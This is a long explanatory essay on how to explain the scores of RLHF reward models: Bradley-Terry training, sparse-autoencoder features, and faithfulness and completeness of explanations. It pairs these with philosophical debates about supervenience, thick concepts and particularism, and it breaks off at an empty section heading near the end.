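# Explaining a Learned Model's Value Judgements by Naming Features, and Where Explanation Fails

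## What a reward model computes and what an explanation of it claims

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would be more likely to choose. Chatbot developers train reward models on human comparisons, then use the scores to train the chatbot itself. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If one answer gets 2.0 and another 0.5, the scores don't show whether accuracy, politeness or layout made the difference. Computer scientists have built methods for naming the features that drive such scores. Philosophers have argued for much longer about a related question, whether any judgement of better or worse must rest on features that are not themselves evaluative. What the methods can show depends on what a reward model computes and on what someone claims by saying that it scored an answer highly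 because of some feature.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers build a reward model from an ordinary language model, which turns text, layer by layer, into long vectors of numbers called activations. In a chatbot, the output layer converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a reward model, developers replace that layer with a far smaller one, which multiplies each entry of the final vector at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *reward-lens*, the paper behind a software library for inspecting such models, Nadaf (2026) writes the score as r = w · h + b, where h is the final vector, w the weights and b a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two reward models Nadaf examined, h has 4,096 entries.

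The training data consist of prompts with two responses each and a label for the better one. The labels come from human annotators, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. The training rule goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the derivation that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r gives

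P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small on average.

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the prompt "What is 17 times 6?" Response A sets out the working in a numbered list, correctly arrives at 102, and scores 2.0. Response B gives 112 in one plain sentence and scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.5), about 82%, to an annotator choosing A. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is 0.20. With equal scores it would be log 2, about 0.693, a value that *OR Else* (2026) also gives, and with the scores swapped it would be 1.70. The correction that training applies scales with 1 − σ(gap), the factor that appears in *The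 Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). This factor is 0.18 for the original scores and 0.82 for the swapped ones, so comparisons that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

If A scored 102.0 and B 100.5, the gap would still be 1.5, the probability would still be 82%, and the loss would be the same. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because the factor e^f(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A reward model could add 50 to every answer about arithmetic and subtract 50 from every poem, and it would fit the comparisons equally well. A score of 2.0 for response A and 1.0 for a sonnet therefore doesn't show which is better,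 because no training pair compared them. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Scores from different models are no easier to compare. On the same set of test pairs, Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 units in the Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 in another model, ArmoRM.

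So an explanation has to account for the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. A feature that both responses have to the same degree cannot explain that difference by itself, though it may affect how much other features count.

### Classifiers and judges

One close relative of the reward model is the evaluative classifier, which assigns a single item to a class such as "correct" or "incorrect". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one family of these, called outcome reward models. They learn from answers that someone has marked right or wrong individually, not from pairs, and they output a probability of correctness that can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's score.

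The other related system is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to act as a judge. The prompt for MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, contains the question and two answers, lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and includes instructions to ignore length and order of presentation and to give a short explanation before the verdict. The judge gives reasons, but its verdict may not depend on them. The term "learned evaluator" covers reward models, evaluative classifiers and judges.

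### Attributes and internal features

An attribute is a property of a text that one can state in words and check by reading, such as "uses a numbered list". An internal feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations, and it exists whether or not anyone has named it. Explanations usually have to link the two, and the link can be wrong.

The most common tool for finding internal features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation vector x as a combination of a few features from a learned list. It computes a much longer list of numbers from x. The common "TopK" version sets all but the k largest of these to zero and uses the resulting list, z, to reconstruct x. In symbols, z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b, and training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the activations, and the matching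 entry of z is the strength of that direction in the current text. Because only a few entries can be active at once, the reconstruction error is lowest when the directions recur across many texts.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an SAE into a reward model, with 16 times as many features as the vector has entries and k set to 3/64 of the number of entries. For a vector of 4,096 entries, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any one response. The score is the sum of each feature's strength times a learned weight, so an inactive feature adds nothing. The SAE's training objective does not measure whether a direction matches a human concept. Zhang and colleagues named the features after training, by collecting the passages that activated each one and having GPT-4o, a language model, describe what those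 passages had in common. Feature 58353 became "Calculations and programming", which leaves out the narrative elements with a technical theme that GPT-4o's fuller description also mentions.

One can test a feature's name, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They had a language model use only the feature's description to mark which of two responses showed the feature more, then correlated its marks with the feature's actual strength on 300 held-out pairs. They kept only features with a statistically significant correlation, and they still treat the descriptions as a starting point, since a short phrase will rarely capture everything that activates a feature.

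### Four meanings of "because"

Someone who says that the reward model prefers response A because of its list could mean that lists predict the model's verdicts, that changing the list changes the verdict, that the model represents lists internally and uses that representation, or that the list makes A the better answer. Comparing A and B alone cannot settle any of these claims, because A is both correct and in list form and B is neither. We also need a correct response without a list and an incorrect response with one. The scores below are invented for four imaginary reward models.

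| Version of the answer | Correctness only | List only | Both, added up | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with list (A) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct, no list | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, with list | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, no list (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models give A over B the same 82%.

In the correctness-only model, the list doesn't affect the score, but it may still predict the verdicts very well. Suppose that the responses come from two chatbots, a strong one that usually writes lists and a weak one that seldom does. Across thousands of pairs, the response with the list will nearly always win. Something similar seems to have happened in Community Alignment, a dataset of human comparisons in which Movva and colleagues found that an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three quarters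 of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely cause. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The reverse also occurs. If every response in a dataset has a list, lists can't predict which one wins, but a model may still score each response lower if someone removes its list.

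A model relies on an attribute if changing that attribute alone would change its score. The test is a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ in one attribute as nearly as possible, since removing a list also tends to change length and line breaks. Comparing the first two rows of the table shows that the correctness-only model does not rely on lists, while the list-only model's score drops by 1.5 without one. For the model that needs both, removing the list from A lowers the score by 1.5, but adding a list to B has no effect. Whether a model relies on an attribute can therefore depend on the starting response.

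A reward model may also represent a feature without using it. A language model that can write numbered lists very probably has an internal feature for them, and a reward model built on it may keep that feature while its output weights ignore it. Even when the weights do pick up a component's output, changing that component may barely change the score. Because the score is a weighted sum, Nadaf could split it exactly into contributions from the 64 main components of each model. Nadaf then replaced each component's activations for the preferred response with those for the rejected one and reran the model. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, components in the last three layers contributed most to the sum, yet replacing them had almost no effect, while a replacement in the first layer moved the score by about 30 units. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256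 in the Skywork model and −0.027 in ArmoRM. The experiment used only one pair for each of three categories, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Nadaf suggests that parallel routes through the network can make up for the loss of a late component, whereas nothing downstream can repair an early one. This explanation is plausible even without these figures.

The remaining claim is that the list makes A better. No experiment on the model can establish this, because it depends on a standard from outside the model. If the standard for an arithmetic question is a right answer, then the list-only model relies on something that does not improve the response, which is what "bias" means. A teacher who wants pupils to see the working might apply a different standard and find no bias. Many philosophers hold that two answers cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other respect (the thesis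 of supervenience), but we cannot work out from this thesis alone which respect that is.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A faithful explanation names what the model's judgement depends on, whether or not that feature deserves credit. For the list-only model, "because of the list" is faithful and "because the answer is correct" is not, though most readers of A and B would accept the second explanation. Good predictions are weak evidence of faithfulness, as the two chatbots show. Evidence from changing the text or the activations is much stronger.

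Completeness is the share of a model's preferences that the named features account for. The four versions of the answer make six possible pairs. For the model that adds up both attributes, ranking by lists alone matches the model's preference in three pairs, gets one wrong and leaves two undecided. Ranking by correctness alone matches four and leaves two undecided. An explanation that names only the list is faithful, because the model does reward lists, but it accounts for only half of the preferences.

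Such a simple count doesn't work on real datasets, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. Movva and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their SAE features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model they trained for comparison reached 0.766. They calculate that the features recover 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. The two averages give about 65%, so they presumably took the ratio separately for each dataset. The 67% is close to a completeness figure but not quite one, because it compares how well the features and the reward model each predict the human labels, and the two could score similarly while getting different pairs right.

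### The labels and the model

*What's In My Human Feedback?* studies labels rather than a reward model. Its SAE works on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses (vectors that a separate model uses to represent their content), not on a reward model's activations. Some independent evidence supports its account of the labels. For 5,000 pairs where annotators had written down their reasons, a language model judged that 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Movva and colleagues still say they cannot be sure that the features cause the choices.

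A reward model is trained on labels, and the label for A over B is the same whether the annotator checked the multiplication or liked the list. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this criticism of the Bradley-Terry objective in general, because it fits the label without any information about which dimensions decided it. If correct answers in the training data usually come with lists, any of the four imaginary models would fit most of the pairs.

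Training also starts from a language model that already has leanings. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. They found large differences between models with similar training, and a tendency to overvalue frequent tokens, which annotators presumably never meant to reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words for individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words for relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank early in training, then levelled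 off about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and in an exploratory test with a third starting model, Qwen, even 100,000 did not close the gap. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the results may not fully carry over to long responses. But the labels were the same in each comparison, so the labels alone cannot explain why the models disagreed.

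## The claim that value judgements must rest on non-evaluative features

If someone calls one film good and another bad, and adds that the two films are alike in every other way, most listeners will suspect a joke or a misunderstanding. Many philosophers think this reaction reveals something about value judgements in general. One can build an argument from it in four premises:

1. **Supervenience.** Two things cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other respect.
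2. **Dependence.** If a thing is good, some of its other features make it good.
3. **Non-evaluative base.** The features at the bottom are ones we can ascribe without calling the thing good or bad, such as its length or the pain it causes.
4. **Reasons.** Whoever judges a thing good owes those features as reasons, or could in principle give them.

If all four premises are true, every sound value judgement rests on non-evaluative features that we can ask the judge to name. But no premise follows from the one before it, and the last two are much more doubtful than the first two.

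### No difference in value without another difference

Philosophers take the word "supervenience", in this sense, from a 1952 book by the British philosopher R. M. Hare. His best-known example is St Francis. *The Truth in 'The Truth in Particularism'* (Roberts 2023) paraphrases it as the claim that two people in the same circumstances, behaving in the same way and alike in every other respect, could not differ only in that one is good and the other is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* adapts another of Hare's examples, in which someone calls one act right and another wrong although the acts are otherwise exactly alike. It also describes a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement with the same sum, the same method, the same abuse of the client's trust and all the same consequences could not be right. Similar examples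 are easy to produce for any value judgement, and a general thesis explains why they all lead to the same conclusion.

Atiq (2020), in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, gives a formal statement:

□ ∀N∈α ∀x [ N(x) → ∃B∈β ( B(x) ∧ □ ∀y ( B(y) → N(y) ) ) ]

Here α is the set of value properties, β is the set of other properties (the "base"), and □ means "necessarily". Whenever a thing x has a value property N, it also has some base property B, and anything else with B must have N. B can be extremely complex, such as a full description of St Francis's life and surroundings. According to Atiq, philosophers mostly read the first □ as a claim about concepts and the second as a claim about what is possible. On this reading, anyone who understands the word "good" can know that some B guarantees goodness without knowing which B it is.

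This is the strong version. The weak version drops the second □, so B and N have to go together only within each possible world (a complete way things could have been). Weak supervenience allows one world where the right acts are always those that maximise happiness, and another where they are always those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. An act could then be right in one world while an otherwise identical act is wrong in the other. Strong supervenience rules this out. Many philosophers prefer it because they cannot accept that basic moral principles just happen to be true in our world. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar point when he contrasted ethics with the physical world, where we do have to accept some arbitrary facts.

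The claim also has a version about judgements, which the philosopher James Klagge distinguished in 1988. In this version, anyone who believes two cases are alike in all base respects but judges them to differ in value makes a mistake. One can accept this without believing that value properties exist.

#### Fred and Bob

The thesis becomes trivial if the base β includes every property. Only Fred has the property of being Fred in the actual world, so nothing else could match him in all respects and differ in value. Atiq therefore limits the base to repeatable properties, which more than one individual could have. The examples seem to assume this limit, since they involve imagining two people or two acts.

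With the limit in place, Atiq finds a difficulty for expressivists, who hold that to judge that one ought to do something is to express a motivation to do it. I may want to treat Fred better than Bob just because he is Fred, even if Bob matches him in every repeatable respect. The desire may be whimsical or unfair, but it makes sense. If value judgements consist of motivations, a judgement that breaks supervenience makes sense too, so supervenience cannot be true just because of what our concepts mean. Atiq, who is an expressivist, concludes that supervenience is an ordinary normative truth, and that someone who breaks it makes a moral mistake but is not confused about words. People who reject expressivism can reply that wanting to favour Fred is different from judging that he deserves it. This reply seems right to me about ordinary talk, but it does not help the expressivist.

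#### Raz's doubts

Joseph Raz raised a different doubt in a 1999 essay, which Roberts reconstructs and defends. Raz agrees that value is not arbitrary, so if one decision is fair and another unfair, some further difference explains why. But he sees no reason to assume that it is non-evaluative. A community acquires its words and concepts by historical accident, and Raz finds no mechanism that would make its non-evaluative vocabulary match its evaluative one. People learn words like "cruel" from examples and from other evaluative words, and they are far better at recognising cruelty in evaluative terms than in neutral ones. Perhaps value supervenes on non-evaluative properties that nobody has yet conceived of, but then the thesis cannot explain the judgements people make now.

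St Francis and the bank manager may seem to make supervenience hard to deny, whatever it does or doesn't explain. Roberts answers, on Raz's behalf, that such examples contain evaluative material. It does seem impossible for a genocide exactly like the one in Rwanda to have been ethically wonderful. But if we remove "genocide", "brutality", "harm" and every evaluative description of the killers' intentions, we may be left only with one group of people killing another, which could have been a tragic accident. She also imagines an adult giving a child sweets, which could be kind, manipulative or callous. Adding that the adult is a parent, at home, who wants to finish a task in peace doesn't settle which, because the child may be diabetic, or the task may be trivial and the child may really want a hug.

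These examples show that a short neutral description leaves the value of an act open, but not that a complete one would. An accident and a massacre differ in what the killers knew, wanted and did beforehand. It seems that much of this can be stated in neutral terms, although Roberts doubts that intentions can be. She grants that non-evaluative features might fix an act's value even if nobody can list them, but claims that we lack good reason to believe they do. So the first premise can still be accepted as stated above, with "some other respect", but the stronger version, with "some non-evaluative respect", already assumes much of the third premise.

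### Good because of something

If value supervenes on non-evaluative features, two things cannot differ in value without differing in those features, but supervenience doesn't explain why this is so. Goodness even supervenes on itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because two things cannot differ in goodness without differing in goodness, but a thing's goodness doesn't explain why it is good.

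The second premise adds that non-evaluative features explain a thing's value. Zangwill (2017), in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, calls his version the Because Constraint. If a thing has a moral property, some natural property makes it so, and anyone who judges that it has the moral property should think that there is such a natural property. If the Roman emperor Caligula did something bad, something made it bad, perhaps his pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. People who call the act bad should think that this, or something like it, made it bad. Zangwill extends the constraint beyond morality. Something about a good coffee-maker makes it good, and a car is illegally parked because of where and when someone parked it.

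Two of Zangwill's examples show how dependence differs from covariation. Suppose that God necessarily approves of all good things and nothing else. Goodness and God's approval would then always go together, but many philosophers would deny that the approval makes things good. Belonging to the set of good things also always goes with goodness, but it doesn't make anything good.

What makes an act wrong may not be enough to guarantee that it is wrong. Suppose that a lie is wrong because it deceives a friend. The same deception might be permissible if it saved the friend's life. A set of features that guarantees the lie's wrongness must therefore include the absence of anything that could have excused it, such as a life at stake. But the lie is wrong because it deceives a friend, not because no life was at stake. Zangwill concludes that each moral fact has one full maker but many sets of features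 that guarantee it, some of which don't include the maker.

Philosophers disagree about how dependence and supervenience are connected. Michael Smith and others use dependence to explain supervenience. Zangwill thinks that both are essential to moral thinking but keeps them separate, because he holds that the features a moral fact depends on don't necessitate it. Few philosophers reject dependence. Raz and Roberts both accept that if something is good, something else about it makes it good.

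A person can meet this constraint without a theory of why the non-evaluative features matter. For example, someone can think an act is wrong just because it involves cutting up one person to save five. The constraint is also a norm that people can break. Zangwill compares those who break it to people who steal while knowing that they ought not to.

### Whether the reasons end in non-evaluative features

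An act may be wrong because it was cruel, but "cruel" is itself an evaluative word. Smith argues that we can always ask what made the act cruel, and that the answers must eventually be non-evaluative, because acts are ultimately bodily movements caused by desires, beliefs and thoughts.

Roberts (2017), in *Depending on the Thick*, follows one such chain of answers. An act was wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person. The harm was gratuitous because nothing justified it, and it was a harm because it was a malicious deceit that damaged the person's welfare. The person was innocent because they had done nothing wrong. After several steps, every answer still contains an evaluative word. Philosophers call concepts like "cruel", "kind" and "courageous" thick because they evaluate a thing and also say something fairly specific about it. Roberts argues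 that an evaluation can be part of the very feature that a thick concept picks out. If the justice of a distribution depends partly on the fairness of the procedure that produced it, we have to evaluate the procedure before we can identify what makes the distribution just. She leaves open that such chains may end in neutral features, but argues that nothing in our concepts guarantees it.

Zangwill accepts that some moral facts rest on others, as the duty to apologise rests on an earlier wrong, but he insists that all moral facts ultimately rest on natural facts. He also doubts that the usual thick concepts are evaluative. "Kind" may simply describe a person's psychology, since someone can be too kind to be a lion tamer. This argument is fairly convincing for "kind" but much less so for "gratuitous" and "unjustified", which seem to have little content left without the evaluation.

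Roberts also argues, in *Why Believe in Normative Supervenience?* (2018) and in the earlier paper, that even when a chain ends in something like pain, pain counts as a reason only because it is morally relevant, and moral relevance is arguably normative. This seems weaker than her argument from thick concepts. A nurse can record that a patient is in pain without judging anything good or bad. It may well be a normative fact that pain matters morally, but that doesn't make pain an evaluative feature.

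Many philosophers state the premise in terms of natural features, and Väyrynen (2009), in *Normative Appeals to the Natural*, asks what supports that version. Someone who says "What you did was bad because it hurt little children" is committed to the claim that hurting them made the act bad, but not to any view about whether hurt is a natural fact. Most people would stand by the judgement if it turned out not to be one. Väyrynen also considers an argument by elimination: value facts hold because of other facts, which must be natural, non-natural or supernatural, and the last two kinds don't exist. Philosophers who believe in non-natural facts have no reason to accept this argument. Even if it worked, it would show only that no other facts are available to explain why value facts hold, not that natural facts can explain this because they are natural. Väyrynen concludes that the premise's supporters,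 who disagree about almost everything else in the theory of value, have no adequate argument for it that they could all accept, though he doesn't conclude that it is false.

"Natural" and "non-evaluative" also differ in meaning. Some philosophers identify goodness with pleasantness, which would make goodness a natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that two situations might then differ only in how pleasant they are. On this theory, they would differ in value without any non-evaluative difference. The third premise is therefore not neutral between theories of value, even though it is very plausible for many individual cases.

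### The demand for reasons

Smith imagines someone who calls a life good, cannot name anything that makes it good, and insists that it is just good. He thinks this person breaks the rules for using the word, because calling a life good carries "an obligation to say why". Roberts similarly describes someone who praises a film but claims to have no reasons and says that nothing about the film made it good. She agrees that the speaker probably hasn't grasped the concept.

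Both speakers fail to name a feature that makes the thing good, and they also deny that there is one. Only the denial conflicts with dependence. Suppose a film critic watches a rough cut and immediately says that it doesn't work. The critic is sure that something is wrong but cannot say what, and colleagues who study the film carefully nearly always come to agree. This critic can accept the first three premises and still have no reasons to offer. Roberts gives everyday cases of the same kind, such as finding a building beautiful at first sight or sensing that an argument goes wrong somewhere. In such cases, people only sometimes look for the features afterwards.

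One response is that the critic has reasons but isn't aware of them. Simon Blackburn compares a moral judge to a device that takes in features of a situation and produces attitudes, and he allows that the judge may not notice the process. Roberts replies that this is possible, but that we can't establish it from ordinary practice, since the process is hidden from the judge and from everyone else. An experiment might do better, for example if an editor changed one scene at a time and recorded when the critic's verdict changed.

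Even a successful experiment might not reveal what makes the film bad. Zangwill warns against confusing what makes an act bad with the judge's evidence that it is bad, and the same distinction applies to films. The critic may be responding to the director's nervous manner at the screening, which could be excellent evidence that the film is bad without being what makes it bad.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that every judge must be able to give reasons on request. The weaker wording, that the judge "could in principle" give them, is ambiguous. If it means that the critic could find the features after enough thought, some good critics will fail the test. If it means only that someone with unlimited time and knowledge could find them, the premise adds little to the third. Reasons still have practical uses that a good track record lacks. Zangwill observes that people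 argue about morality by moving from one case to another and challenging each other to explain why two cases differ. Nobody can argue this way with a critic who only gives verdicts.

### What the argument requires of a learned evaluator

These arguments are about human judges, so applying them to a learned evaluator is an inference. A reward model with fixed weights is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so two responses to the same prompt can differ in score only if their texts differ. The score therefore trivially supervenes on the text. A teacher might mark Fred's essay above Bob's identical one because it is Fred's, but a reward model cannot do this unless its input includes the names.

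A model can give identical inputs identical scores without basing those scores on features such as clarity or accuracy. Suppose that a program scores essays between 0 and 1 using a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles any text into a number. Identical essays always get the same score, so the scores supervene on the text, but moving a comma produces an unrelated score. No attribute such as clarity or accuracy lies behind the scores, and it would be pointless to look for reasons. A trained reward model is very different from this program, but only experiments on the model can show that.

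The match between text and score also holds only within a single model. The Llama and Gemma reward models that Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained on the same preference data ranked the same words differently. This resembles weak supervenience, if each model is treated as a possible world. If value supervenes strongly, one answer cannot be both better and worse than another by the same standard. In that case, when two models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one model must be wrong.

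A language model used as a judge may not satisfy even the first premise. Developers often have such models generate their words partly at random, so the same two answers can get different verdicts on different runs. Without the randomness, swapping the order of the two answers may still change the verdict, even though neither answer has changed. The model is then a fixed function, so its verdict always supervenes on the whole input, but it may not supervene on the features of the answers, which the verdict is supposed to be about.

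A reward model computes its score from token numbers, which are non-evaluative, so Blackburn's picture of a device that turns features into verdicts fits reward models better than it fits people. But the second and third premises are about what makes an answer good, which may have nothing to do with what causes its score. A full record of the calculation doesn't satisfy the fourth premise either, because anyone with the weights could print every multiplication that led to a score of 2.0 without naming one feature that makes the answer good. To give reasons, someone would have to name attributes that a reader can check, show that the score depends on them, and defend the claim that they make the answer good. There may be no short list of such attributes, even though the model is a fixed function. If Roberts is right about thick concepts, the best description of what a model has learned from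 human choices might also need evaluative words such as "considerate".

A reward model makes no claims, so it would be odd to say that it owes anyone reasons. But the developer who trains a chatbot on its scores treats the higher-scoring response as better, and users can reasonably ask the developer why. The developer could point to the model's accuracy on new comparisons, much as the critic's colleagues could point to the critic's record. That accuracy is a good reason to trust the scores for similar responses, but it is much weaker evidence for a new kind of response. In that case, the developer would need to know which features the scores depend on.

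## Whether evaluative concepts can be spelled out in non-evaluative terms

It may be impossible to say which features a human value judgement depends on in an answer short enough to read. A developer who asks the same question about a model's score usually hopes for such an answer. Even if the cruelty of a remark depends entirely on non-evaluative features, it doesn't follow that anyone can write a rule for getting from those features to the word "cruel". The philosophers Frank Sibley, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy each argued that such rules are impossible. Their critics reply that people couldn't learn evaluative words at all if there were no pattern to learn.

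### Sibley's pink vase

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, separates two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes can confirm that a painting uses pale blues and has kneeling figures in the foreground. To see that it is serene or lacks balance, a person also needs taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things. He accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary visible and audible features, so a vase may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines. But he denies that such features ever guarantee delicacy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

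1. If non-aesthetic features governed the use of "delicate", some set of them would be enough to settle that a thing is delicate.
2. However fully someone describes a thing in non-aesthetic terms, we can believe the description and still sensibly doubt that the thing is delicate.
3. So non-aesthetic features do not govern the use of "delicate".

Suppose a friend describes a vase over the phone as pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled. The vase may be delicate, but it could equally be insipid or anaemic, because pale colours, slimness and a lack of sharp contrast are typical of all three. More detail of the same kind won't settle which it is. Sibley adds that a failed picture in the manner of Degas may share more lines and colours with a successful one than either shares with a good Fragonard.

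Like many ordinary words, "delicate" has no strict definition, but Sibley thinks it differs from words such as "intelligent" and "contract". Being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress cancels it. But even an assurance that a vase has no harsh angles or loud colours doesn't settle whether it is delicate.

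Sibley admits some exceptions. Features can rule an aesthetic word out, since a painting made up only of pale blue and grey bars on a fawn ground cannot be garish. A glass may be more delicate the thinner it is. He even allows that a face with one eye missing and the other rheumy, a warty nose and a greenish pallor may have to be ugly. He thinks such cases are rare, but they show that the second premise is not true of every aesthetic word.

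A complete description is a harder problem for Sibley. A file could record the exact shape and colour of every point on a delicate vase. If value supervenes on such features, any exact copy must also be delicate, so fitting the description is sufficient for being delicate. Sibley could reply that nobody can know this until someone has looked at one of the copies, and that the description is no help in judging a vase with a slightly different curve. This reply seems right, but it narrows his conclusion. Since exact copies don't need a general rule, his argument counts only against rules that cover many different vases.

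Sibley also sets aside the question of whether a work is good overall, which is closer to what a reward model scores. His second premise is plausible for a poem but much less plausible for the answer to "What is 17 times 6?", where being correct is nearly enough to make the answer good.

### What cruel acts have in common

According to the standard theory that Hoffmann, in *Normativity and Thick Aesthetic Concepts*, examines, "delicate" is a thick concept, like "cruel". The mix of description and evaluation in such concepts suggests a way to get a rule after all. Perhaps "cruel" combines a description, such as "causes a certain kind of suffering", with an attitude of disapproval. We could then discard the attitude and keep the description. McDowell criticised this idea in 1981, and one can set out his argument in three steps:

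1. If an evaluative word combined a description with a separate attitude, someone without the attitude could master the description and use it to pick out the same things.
2. Supervenience does not guarantee that such a description exists. It requires exact duplicates to get the same verdict, but the things that get that verdict need have nothing else in common that one could state in non-evaluative terms.
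3. So we cannot assume that evaluative words divide into a description and an attitude.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes three examples of cruelty from the philosopher Margaret Little: kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. Defining cruelty as "causes distress" is too broad, because a spinal tap also causes distress but isn't cruel. "Causes distress without benefiting the one who suffers" gets all four cases right, but it also covers beating someone in a chess final or turning down a proposal of marriage, which need not be cruel. "Causes needless distress" seems to exclude these, but to decide whether the distress was needless, we have to judge what would have justified it. These failures show why people suspect that no non-evaluative definition would work, but they don't prove it.

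Simon Blackburn named this idea shapelessness. Väyrynen separates a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, the meaning of "good" includes no non-evaluative description of what good things share. On the strong version, good things share no feature that can be described in non-evaluative terms, whatever "good" means. A hedonist who thinks that all and only pleasant things are good must reject the strong version but can accept the weak one, because "good" may not mean "pleasant".

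McDowell's argument doesn't establish the strong version. Väyrynen points out that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature, and the boldest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it may be true for all we know.

Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness has much to do with value. "Painful", "horse" and "red" are hard to define without using the word itself or something close to it. Some biological terms for body structures have the same problem, because a structure can keep its role after researchers remove a gene that normally helps to build it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* mentions that many philosophers have spent their careers trying and failing to define knowledge or truth. If Väyrynen is right, shapelessness cannot support the large conclusions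 about ethics that some philosophers draw from it. But "considerate" would be no easier to define in non-evaluative terms, so a model's preference for considerate answers would be just as hard to explain.

### Features that count both ways

Sibley noticed that a regular metre gives one poem its power and makes another monotonous. Dancy holds that reasons in general behave like this. In his view, called holism, a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another act and count against a third. His main argument, as Benedict Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, presents it, relies on the idea that reasons for belief and reasons for action have the same structure:

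1. Reasons for belief can change direction. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to think it is red. If I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue.
2. Reasons for action have the same structure as reasons for belief.
3. So reasons for action can change direction too.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second needs support from cases, and Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) describes two of Dancy's. In one, a father hurts his daughter while removing a pin from her heel, and Dancy claims that the pain doesn't count against what he does. But a painless method would have been better, which is easier to explain if the pain does count against the act and the need to remove the pin outweighs it.

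The other case works better. Borrowing a book normally gives me a reason to return it, but that reason disappears if I learn that the lender stole it. A critic can say that the real reason was always that I borrowed the book from its owner, and that this always counts in favour of returning it. The reply works for the book, but it adds a condition to the reason, and further cases may require more conditions.

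Dancy goes on to defend particularism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, its strongest defensible form is the view that sound moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles, which are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person can do without. Generalists think it does depend on them. Aristotle held a related view, that moral generalisations are true only for the most part, as the encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* notes.

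Holism doesn't by itself establish particularism. Many staircases have two switches for one light. Raising the first switch turns the light on if the second is down, and off if the second is up, so "up" doesn't always count in favour of light. We can still state the rule in one sentence: the light is on when the switches are in different positions. A reward model that rewards lists only in how-to answers would be just as easy to describe.

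Particularists therefore need the exceptions to keep multiplying. It is not enough that a feature sometimes counts for a judgement and sometimes against it. Simon Kirchin, whom Väyrynen quotes, tries to show this with a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share it anyway. Kirchin thinks such variations can go on indefinitely. A few examples cannot establish this, but anyone who proposes a rule for "kind" has to say where the variations stop.

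### The argument from learning

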